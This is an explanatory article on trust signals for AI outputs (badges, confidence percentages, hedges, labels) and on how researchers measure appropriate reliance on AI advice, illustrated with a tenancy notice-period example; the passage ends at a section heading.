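# Conditional and Graded Trust Signals for AI Outputs

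## Trust, reliance and the signals that inform them

A trust signal is anything that accompanies an AI system's output and bears on how far a user should rely on it. Examples include "Verified" badges, confidence percentages, cautious wording, coloured text and links to sources. Many trust signals are binary, such as a badge that an answer either has or lacks. Researchers and designers have also proposed more informative signals. A graded signal has more than two levels. A conditional signal applies only to stated questions, settings or users. An evidence-attached signal points the user to the material it is based on.

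These proposals exist because people often cannot tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether it is right, and checking every answer would use up much of the time the chatbot saves. The ideas behind the proposals are older than chatbots. Many come from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automated equipment, and some from the philosophy of trust.

### One answer, five signals

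Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice their landlord must give before they have to leave. It replies, "Your landlord must give you at least two months' notice."

Whether that is right depends on things the tenant did not mention, including the date. Under the old English rules, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a landlord could end the most common kind of private tenancy after its fixed term with two months' notice and no reason. Since 1 May 2026, landlords in England have had to give a reason, called a ground for possession. The government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* (2026) puts the notice at "usually 4 months", with shorter periods for some grounds. *Grounds for possession* (2026), the guidance for landlords, lists four months if the landlord wants to sell or move in, four weeks for rent arrears, two weeks for breaking another term of the tenancy, and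 no notice period for antisocial behaviour. Scotland has its own law, under which the notice period is 28 or 84 days, depending on the ground and how long the tenant has lived in the property, according to mygov.scot's *Eviction if you have a private residential tenancy*. Different rules apply to lodgers, students in halls and tenants of councils or housing associations.

"Two months" was a good answer about a landlord's notice for many English tenants in April 2026, but a bad one for most of them in May. It is still correct for a few grounds, such as when a landlord needs the home for a farm worker. It is also the notice that an English tenant must now give the landlord, so it correctly answers a related question. Official summaries differ too. A second government guide, *Assured periodic tenancies*, describes the landlord's notice as "usually at least 2 months" and up to four. A tenant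 who checked the chatbot's answer might therefore conclude that it was wrong or roughly right, depending on which government page they read.

The same sentence could reach the tenant with any of five signals.

| Signal | What the tenant sees | What the tenant can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Badge | A green tick and the word "Verified" | The answer, or perhaps the chatbot, passed some check |
| Percentage | "Confidence: 80%" | A degree of confidence, with no conditions |
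| Hedge | "Probably two months, but it can depend on your tenancy" | A rough degree, and a hint of a condition |
| Highlighted phrase | "At least two months" in amber | Which words carry the doubt |
| Link | A link to section 8 of the Housing Act 1988 | Where to check, with no degree of confidence |

None of the five signals guarantees much by itself. Even the link, which looks the most reliable because it leads to the law, can lead to an outdated copy. One online copy of section 8 of the Housing Act 1988 includes changes only up to 1 March 2025, fourteen months before the new rules began. A tenant who followed a link to it would be checking the answer against old law.

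The tenant also cannot tell what the badge applies to. It could be a signal about the whole system, meaning that somebody tested the chatbot and found it generally accurate, or about a single output, meaning that a person or program checked this particular sentence. The difference matters because a chatbot with a good record over many questions can still answer this one wrongly. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make this point in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* about measures of how well people and AI systems perform together. These measures summarise past cases in which the right answers are known, but they do not establish whether someone facing a new case should rely on the AI, their own judgement or some other source.

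### Believing an answer and acting on it

A tenant who thinks the chatbot's answer of "two months" is probably right trusts it, and relies on it by then writing to the landlord to refuse to leave any earlier. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment, makes this distinction, which has held up well. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It treats reliance as behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, and the attitude influences an intention, which the person may or may not act on.

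Whether people rely on a machine also depends on things other than trust. Lee and See mention workload, lack of time, people's confidence in their own ability and the effort of using the machine. A tenant might doubt the chatbot but go along with it because the advice line has closed for the weekend. Another might trust it and still ring the advice line because losing a home is serious. Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See acknowledge, although they simplify it to using or not using the automation. The tenant can rely on "two months" enough to stop worrying tonight without being willing to use it in court.

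The gap between attitude and behaviour also appears in research on AI. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review studies in which people report trusting a system and then do not use it. They also describe the reverse in a cross-cultural study, where participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Survey questions about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour.

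Researchers gave a group of pilots false automated alerts with an instruction to shut off an engine. Every pilot who received the alert shut the engine off. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut off an engine in response to such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contrary information, even when that information is correct. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow a bad suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. A tenant who moves out after two months because a chatbot said to, when the law allows four, makes an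 error of commission. A tenant in Glasgow who never wonders whether Scottish law differs, because no warning appeared, makes an error of omission. Highlighting doubtful phrases in a chatbot's answer may therefore lead users to assume the unhighlighted text is safe.

The usual explanations for automation bias are that people save effort where they can, credit machines with better analysis than their own, and try less hard when they share a task. Experts are susceptible as well as novices, and training has reduced errors of commission more readily than errors of omission. People can also rely on automation too little. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

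Some philosophers consider it a category error to speak of trusting an AI system because, in their view, trust involves expectations about another's goodwill or commitments, which software does not have. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) answers that people can trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed and developed it, and that the concept of trust is useful because dealing with AI involves uncertainty. On either view, the tenant still has to decide whether to act on the answer.

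### Why the answer itself gives so little away

A neighbour who does not know the notice period will often show it by pausing, speaking vaguely or suggesting someone else to ask. Chatbots give fewer such signs. A chatbot's language model builds a reply by repeatedly selecting a likely next piece of text, and a false sentence can be as likely and as smooth as a true one. "At least two months' notice" has the same grammar and assured tone whether it is based on the current law or last year's.

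Everett and colleagues report that people judge competence quickly and from minimal cues, and that they judge AI systems the same way. Some of those cues, such as wording, have nothing to do with accuracy. Lee and See describe research in which a computer that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while one that used phrases like "Perhaps you should do this" tended to appeal to submissive users.

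Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use the example of a well-designed interface. Interface quality and accuracy tend to go together, because a developer with a large budget can pay for both. But the interface does not cause the accuracy, so trust based on the interface would stay the same if the predictions got worse. Fluent prose plausibly works the same way. It may help a little in choosing between chatbots, since one that writes very clumsily is probably bad at other things. But a tenant has to choose between two answers from one chatbot, and fluency does not help when both answers are equally fluent.

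### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If fluency cannot guide reliance, something else has to. Lee and See describe well-guided trust in terms of three properties.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust and can lead to misuse. Trust below it is distrust, in their terms, and can lead to disuse. (Researchers also apply the word to signals: a percentage is calibrated if answers marked 80% prove right about 80% of the time.)

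Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. It is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

Trust can be specific in two ways. It has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions or modes, not just those of the system as a whole. It has high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, including changes caused by the situation.

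Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about landlords who want to sell, 60% of the time about rent arrears and 25% of the time about lodgers, and that users ask about each equally often. Its overall accuracy is 60%. A user who gives every answer 60% trust is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution, and so trusts the answers about sales too little and those about lodgers too much.

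The concepts of resolution and specificity described much of the purpose of graded and conditional signals two decades before anyone attached such signals to chatbot answers. A badge with two states can distinguish at most two levels of reliability, so it must group together two of the accuracies 95%, 60% and 25%, while a graded signal can separate all three. Functional specificity calls for a signal that differs between the lodger's question and the arrears question. Temporal specificity calls for one that changed on 1 May 2026, when a correct answer became wrong although nobody had changed the chatbot.

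Matching trust to a system's abilities was easier for Lee and See's readers, because the modes of an automatic controller are part of its design and an operator can learn them. A chatbot has a single text box, and nothing in it marks where good answers about sales give way to bad answers about lodgers, so users cannot adjust their trust to match.

### Trusted to do what?

Jacovi and colleagues approach the same problem by defining trust. They argue that all trust in AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts a system to keep to a particular contract, whether written or merely understood. The statement "I trust this chatbot" is incomplete until it names a contract, such as giving the current minimum notice for a private tenancy in England. The contract also includes the context, since a model may do well on cases like those in its training data and badly on unusual ones.

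Jacovi and colleagues conclude that "trust in model correctness" depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that separate correct cases from incorrect ones, rather than on general performance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right half the time, which is no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, the user can anticipate which answers will be right and may reasonably trust the model on those, although its accuracy has not changed. In the tenancy question, a chatbot that was always right about England and always wrong about Scotland would be very useful to anyone who knew this.

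Trust can be undeserved even when the contract is clear. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person's belief that a system will keep its contract may have no connection with the system's actual trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if it results from that capability. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

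The experiment also suggests a test for trust signals, though Jacovi and colleagues do not frame it that way. The test is whether the signal would change if the chatbot's tenancy answers became worse. A badge that the company awarded once, after an audit in 2025, would stay green. Trust based on such a badge is unwarranted even when the answers are right.

*Trust in AI* (2022) defines a "contractual trustworthiness score" as a person's subjective estimate of how likely a model is to succeed on a stated contract, given evidence about the model's behaviour. The score is graded, conditional on the contract and based on evidence, so one formula combines three features that later proposals for trust signals often treat separately. How closely a human should stay involved depends on the risks and consequences of an error as well as the score, and a tenant may lose their home because of an error.

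### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years, mostly about professions and public institutions, that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, rather than to increase trust overall. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," O'Neill told an audience in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives an example of each mistake. Investors handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents risked measles for their children because they mistrusted a vaccine. Companies that make AI systems have an obvious interest in users trusting them more, but a signal that raised trust in every chatbot answer would prevent unwarranted mistrust while causing more misplaced trust.

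O'Neill also objects to treating trust as one overall quantity. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) gives the example of a person who might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack. Pollsters who ask whether people trust doctors average over such distinctions. People usually need to judge whether a particular claim or promise is reliable. The tenant needs to judge the claim about two months, and general opinions about chatbots are of little use for that.

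To judge a claim, people need evidence they can assess, and O'Neill's argument on this point counts against some evidence-attached signals as well as badges. In the auditing lecture, she criticises consent forms so complex that patients sign without understanding them. She also criticises school league tables, which anyone can read, but only because their compilers have made doubtful assumptions, such as that exam marks in all subjects are equivalent. A "Verified" badge is rather like the league table, while a bare link to the statute is closer to the consent form. The tenant who clicks on the link finds a sentence that begins "The court shall not entertain proceedings for possession of a dwelling-house", and still has to work out how many months' notice the landlord must give.

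## What counts as appropriate reliance and how it is measured

People rely appropriately on an AI system when they accept its right answers and reject or check its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is called overreliance, and rejecting right ones is called underreliance. To find out whether a badge or a confidence percentage helps, researchers need to count both kinds of error. Many studies instead measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust the system, how often they agree with it, or how many questions they get right in the end. All of these can rise without people getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

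### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Suppose tenants ask a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions, such as "Can my landlord evict me with two months' notice?" The chatbot gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, a tenant who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. The table compares three invented versions of the chatbot. One has no trust signal, one adds "this may be wrong" to every answer (a blanket hedge), and one puts warnings mostly on wrong answers (a discriminating signal).

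| | No signal | Blanket hedge | Discriminating signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 49 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| All answers accepted | 84 | 61 | 75 |
| Final score | 72 | 67 | 81 |

With no signal, the tenants get 63 questions right by accepting right answers and 9 by rejecting wrong ones. The hedge cuts overreliance from 70% of the wrong answers to 40%, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance. But the tenants also reject 14 more right answers, and their score drops from 72 to 67. They would have scored 70 by accepting every answer. The discriminating signal reduces overreliance just as much without leading them to reject any more right answers.

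Agreement with the chatbot falls in both cases, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the useful signal from the harmful one.

Final accuracy is more informative, but it can also mislead. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that people with no ability to spot errors still score higher the more advice they accept, as long as the AI does better than chance. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who accepts half its answers at random will score 50% on average, and someone who accepts them all will score 70%. A signal can therefore raise accuracy just by making people accept more advice. Something similar may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped participants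 tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Schoeffer and colleagues separate how much advice people accept from how well they choose it. Their quality score runs from 0, for the worst result possible at a given level of acceptance, to 1, for the best. The tenants with no signal accepted 84 answers, so they could have got anywhere from 54 to 86 questions right. They got 72 right, which gives a quality score of 0.56, whereas accepting 84 answers at random would give 0.30 on average. The discriminating signal raises the tenants' score to 0.72, while the random score stays at 0.30. The hedge raises the tenants' score only to 0.60, and random acceptance at its lower level of acceptance would give 0.39. The hedge therefore mainly makes tenants accept fewer answers and does not improve their choice of which to accept.

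Trust questionnaires measure appropriate reliance even less directly. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 between people's reported trust in an AI system and how often they agreed with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on a system and how often they followed its advice, but the self-reports still accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

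### Counting changes of mind

Some of the tenants who "accept" an answer already believed it. To exclude them, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then ask again. They calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
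- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which people keep their right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's, because when the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on.

Suppose the tenants' first answers are right on 60 of the 100 questions. They and the chatbot are both right on 40 and both wrong on 10, and the tenants never change an answer that the chatbot shares. They disagree on the other 50, where the chatbot is right on 30 and the tenants are right on 20. With no signal, the tenants switch to the chatbot's answer on 23 of those 30, so their relative AI reliance is 77%. They keep their own answer on only 9 of those 20, so their relative self-reliance is 45%. The hedge changes these figures to 30% and 90%, while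 the discriminating signal gives 77% and 90%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%, so they were much better at resisting bad advice than at taking good advice. An overall accuracy score would not have shown this difference. The ratios also suit questions with more than two answers, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses them for choices between a cold, influenza and dengue.

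It is less clear how high the ratios need to be. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when people perform better with the AI than either they or the AI do alone. By that standard, the tenants pass with no signal (72 against the chatbot's 70), fail with the hedge and pass easily with the discriminating signal. The participants in the hotel-review experiment failed. The standard is reasonable when people and the AI have different strengths, but it seems too strict when the AI is almost always right. A tenant who sensibly followed a 99%-accurate chatbot on every question would fail because they would only equal its score.

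### Relying too much or choosing badly

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance combines two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions.

Their measure starts with the reliance level, which is the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It then compares the person's score with those of imaginary, perfectly rational decision-makers:

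1. The baseline is the best score available from one fixed rule, either always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.
2. The benchmark is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses between the answers as well as that information allows.
3. The constrained benchmark is the best score a rational decision-maker could expect if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

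Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

The baseline for the tenants is 70. If we generously assume that a rational tenant could work out who was right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 90, because both answers are wrong on the other 10 questions. With no signal, the real tenants follow the chatbot in 34 of the 50 disagreements. A rational tenant who had to follow it equally often would take all 30 of its right answers and 4 wrong ones, and score 86. The real tenants score 72, so they lose 4 questions by relying too much and 14 by choosing badly. Dividing these losses by the 20 questions between baseline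 and benchmark gives 0.2 and 0.7.

| | No signal | Blanket hedge | Discriminating signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which tenants follow the chatbot | 34 | 11 | 25 |
| Questions lost by relying too much or too little | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| Questions lost by choosing badly | 14 | 4 | 4 |

The hedge replaces one problem with another, since most of the tenants' loss now comes from underreliance. Their small discrimination loss does not mean that they have become good at judging when to follow the chatbot. A tenant who never followed it would have no discrimination loss, because that tenant would not be choosing when to follow it.

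Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, general warnings to trust the AI less would have achieved little, and participants needed help identifying doubtful answers.

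The size of that discrimination loss is less certain. Almost every case was different, and the main method for estimating the benchmark in effect gave the rational decision-maker knowledge of how each case turned out, which no real participant could have. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser method, designed to avoid this problem, supported the same conclusions.

The framework also lets researchers weight some mistakes more heavily than others. They could count moving out two months early as a far worse error than spending ten minutes checking a correct answer.

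### What asking first does to people

Schemmer and colleagues' ratios and Guo and colleagues' measure depend on what people would have answered without the AI. Asking people for their own answers first may change how they behave afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, asking first reduced overreliance, perhaps because people had to think before they saw the advice.

Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university support office and to predict whether students would graduate or drop out. Everyone saw the same 15 students, and the simulated AI was wrong about four of them. Some participants saw its prediction immediately (the one-step workflow), while others had to answer first and could then revise their answer after seeing the prediction (the two-step workflow). The two-step group accepted significantly more of the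 wrong predictions, with or without explanations.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's view, but the experiment did not test that explanation. It also included only four wrong predictions and used imaginary stakes, so it does not show that two-step workflows generally increase overreliance. It does undermine the assumption that asking people for a first answer does not affect how much they rely on the AI. Few tenants write down a guess before they consult a chatbot, so a signal that works in a two-step experiment may work differently for them. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow people will use.

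### Lucky and unlucky acceptances

A simple count of right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected can score a careless user above a careful one. Suppose a tenant in Glasgow asks about the notice period for rent arrears, and the chatbot, which answers every question from English law, gives the English period of four weeks. The tenant accepts this without thinking, and it happens to be right because the tenant's notice period under Scottish law is 28 days. Another tenant checks that a chatbot has a nearly perfect record on English notice periods and then accepts its answer, which turns out to be one of its rare errors.

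In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review for Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu favour a distinction by Fok and Weld that avoids this problem. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the answer proved right. Strategy-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI could have been expected beforehand to do better than the person. By the strategy-graded standard, the careful tenant relied appropriately and the Glasgow tenant did not.

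The strategy-graded standard is better for judging a single decision, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to establish what the person could reasonably have expected. Over many unrelated questions, the two standards give mostly similar results because good and bad luck cancel out. Their results can still differ when many answers go wrong together, as answers about "two months" did when the law in England changed on 1 May 2026.

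### "I don't know"

A tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer may call an advice line before deciding whether to accept it. That is often the best choice, but an experiment that requires a final yes or no cannot record it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose them because the AI model they used almost always got them wrong. In the first four experiments participants could ask for the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

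| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, participants with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Some of them must therefore have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Participants with the AI were also much more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

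Financial incentives helped a little. Participants asked for advice less often and got more questions right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without the AI. In experiment 4, the averages imply that participants with the AI lost about 39 cents over the six questions and those without it lost about 4 cents, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

These results do not show how often people should say "I don't know" when using an ordinary chatbot. The AI was wrong by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when it is usually right. They also did not record whether participants checked answers elsewhere. Still, the effect was large in all five experiments, and studies of trust signals would miss it unless they let people decline. The payment rule Marcoccia and colleagues used is one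 way to score that choice.

### What reviewers recommend

Researchers have not settled on a common measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the topic. Sixteen reported final accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance as a separate measure. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance measure.

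Even studies that use the same term may measure it differently. When a person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the traditional approach counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. For the tenants with no signal, overreliance is 70% by the traditional count and 55% by theirs. Passi and colleagues borrow the term "correct AI reliance" from Schemmer and colleagues but include people who were right from the start, which raises the tenants' rate from 77% to 90%.

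Raees and Papangelis recommend standard measures of whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect, with equal attention to overreliance and underreliance. They also want more realistic tasks, more participants who know the subject (20 of the 22 studies used novices) and studies that follow reliance over time. Schoeffer and colleagues' framework suggests a modest first step for studies with yes-or-no questions: reporting the AI's accuracy, the share of its answers people accepted and people's final accuracy. Readers can then work out how many right and wrong answers people accepted.

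Chatbots create a further difficulty, which both Passi and colleagues and Raees and Papangelis raise. Most measures treat an answer as wholly right or wrong and assume that the researcher knows which, but a chatbot's answer can be partly right. For example, it might correctly tell a tenant that the landlord needs a legal ground for eviction, then give the wrong notice period for that ground. The tenant should accept the first claim and check the second, but a measure that records only whether they accepted the whole answer cannot show whether they did.

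## Binary trust labels and the case for replacing them

Four kinds of binary label are common, and each means something different. All four could appear on the tenant's screen and be accurate while "two months" was wrong.

| Label | What it means | Why "two months" could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certification mark on the chatbot | An auditor examined the system and judged that it met a standard | The audit was about data protection, or took place before the law changed |
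| "AI-generated" tag | Software produced the text | The tag is about where the text came from, and right and wrong answers both carry it |
| "Verified" badge on the answer | The answer passed some check | The check used an outdated copy of the Housing Act |
| Standing warning that the chatbot can make mistakes | Some of the chatbot's answers are wrong | The warning appears under every answer, so it does not reveal which ones |

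Only the badge can vary between answers from the same chatbot. The other labels stay the same whatever the tenant asks, so at most they affect whether the tenant uses the chatbot and how cautiously.

### Why one threshold cannot suit everyone

A company that awards badges has to decide how reliable an answer must be to earn one. No single threshold suits every user, because users differ in how much an error would harm them and how easily they can check an answer.

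Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The tenant can rely on it as it stands, or check it first at a cost c in time and trouble. An error that nobody catches costs L. Relying unchecked therefore costs (1 − p)L on average, and it pays only when

(1 − p)L < c

which is the same as saying that p must be above 1 − c/L.

Suppose a tenant gets an answer that is 95% likely to be right, and checking it costs $1. If an error would cost $10, relying on the answer unchecked costs $0.50 on average, so the tenant should rely on it. If an error would cost $100, the average rises to $5, so the tenant should check, even though the answer is just as reliable.

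| User | Cost of checking (c) | Cost of an error (L) | Rely unchecked if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant who is only curious | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| A tenant about to move out | 1 | 100 | 99% |
| The same tenant, if checking means a day off work | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| A housing adviser who knows where to look | 0.1 | 100 | 99.9% |

If the company gives a badge to every answer that is at least 95% likely to be right, the curious tenant may waste time checking unbadged answers that are 92% likely to be right. The tenant about to move out may rely on badged answers that are 96% likely to be right, although checking one would be worth four times the cost.

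Knowing the badge's average accuracy does not help the tenant about to move out identify the weak answers. If badged answers are right 99.2% of the time overall, the tenant does best to rely on all of them, including the weakest. With a separate reliability figure for each answer, the tenant could check just the weak ones.

The calculation assumes that checking always finds the error. If checking finds only a share d of errors, relying on the answer without checking is better when (1 − p)dL is less than c. If a check catches only one error in ten, the tenant about to move out should not check a 95% answer, even though the answer is no more likely to be right than before. Looking up the old version of section 8 is roughly this kind of check. The calculation also assumes that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer and that only average costs matter, whereas someone who could not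 cope with losing their home would check more readily.

A single threshold can work well when mistakes have similar consequences for every user, as in a council team that uses a chatbot to draft one kind of letter.

### What people infer from a missing label

People also draw conclusions from the absence of a label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings on false news headlines. Someone who sees warnings on some headlines knows that fact-checkers are at work. A headline without a warning may not have been checked, or it may have been checked and passed. Because it may have passed, even a perfectly rational reader should believe it a little more than if no headlines had warnings.

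In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had used. Participants who saw no warnings gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw warnings gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a warning and 0.229 to false headlines without one. These effects are small, but 21.5% of the participants asked about unmarked headlines thought fact-checkers had verified them.

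The second experiment used a more obvious label, a red "FALSE" stamp, and measured which headlines 1,568 people would consider sharing. The stamp reduced willingness to share false headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness rose to 36.2% for false headlines without a stamp.

The stamps still did more good than harm, because they covered three-quarters of the false headlines. If both effects stayed the same size, stamps on less than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news overall. In practice the harmful effect would probably shrink, since people have less reason to read a missing stamp as approval when they know fact-checkers check few headlines.

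Pennycook and colleagues also found that adding a "TRUE" stamp to headlines verified as true eliminated the implied truth effect and even reversed it slightly, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. This remedy replaces the binary label with one that has three states, since a headline can be marked "TRUE", marked "FALSE" or left unmarked.

The experiments used political headlines, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. If a chatbot marks only the answers it has found doubtful, users may assume the rest are verified. If it marks only verified answers, users may think worse of unchecked ones.

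### Tags for AI content and marks for audited systems

An "AI-generated" tag can change how accurate people think a text is without giving them any evidence about its accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT. The tag lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy but had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

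The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people in Britain knew little about generative AI. The tag had less effect on participants who had first read an explanation of the technology, so its effect may be smaller now.

Labels that mark images as AI-generated can make people too trusting of some claims and too doubtful of others. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 1,354 people news posts with images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims paired with AI-generated images, as lawmakers who require such labels hope. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims paired with labelled AI images. They seem to have used the label as a guide to whether a claim was true, although it only indicates the image's origin.

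Certification marks are closer to a judgement of quality. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as a way to tell users that qualified auditors have found a system trustworthy, and concludes from interviews and a survey that they could increase warranted trust. However, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, cite one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. One proposed explanation is that labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems, because people have already made up their minds about very good and very bad ones.

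Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about prototype labels for AI models. The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the labels were and whether the certifier was credible. They disagreed about whether companies should be able to certify their own systems.

Even a label that reliably raised trust might not help people rely on AI more appropriately. For example, a certificate based on a tenant-advice chatbot's overall record would also encourage tenants to accept its answers on subjects it handles badly.

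### Telling people to be careful

A standing warning is like the blanket hedge that made tenants reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. There is some evidence of this effect for news. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes earlier research in which general warnings reduced belief in both true and false headlines, and specific labels worked better.

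Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested the effect of telling people to stay sceptical of an AI's advice. Across four experiments, 131 people sorted images into two categories, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 45% and then recovered. All participants learned that the AI could make errors, and about half were also told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

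The AI's advice helped both groups tell the categories apart, improving their scores on a measure of this ability by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. Peters and Scharlau describe this result as worse performance in their summary, but as no change with a small tendency to worsen in their discussion, which fits the numbers better. The sceptical group did benefit less from right advice, and it was not clearly better protected against wrong advice. Only one of the four experiments suggested that the instruction helped.

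Participants received the instruction before they started, whereas a chatbot's warning usually stays on the screen. This difference may matter. Peters and Scharlau mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible did reduce overreliance.

### When a simple label helps

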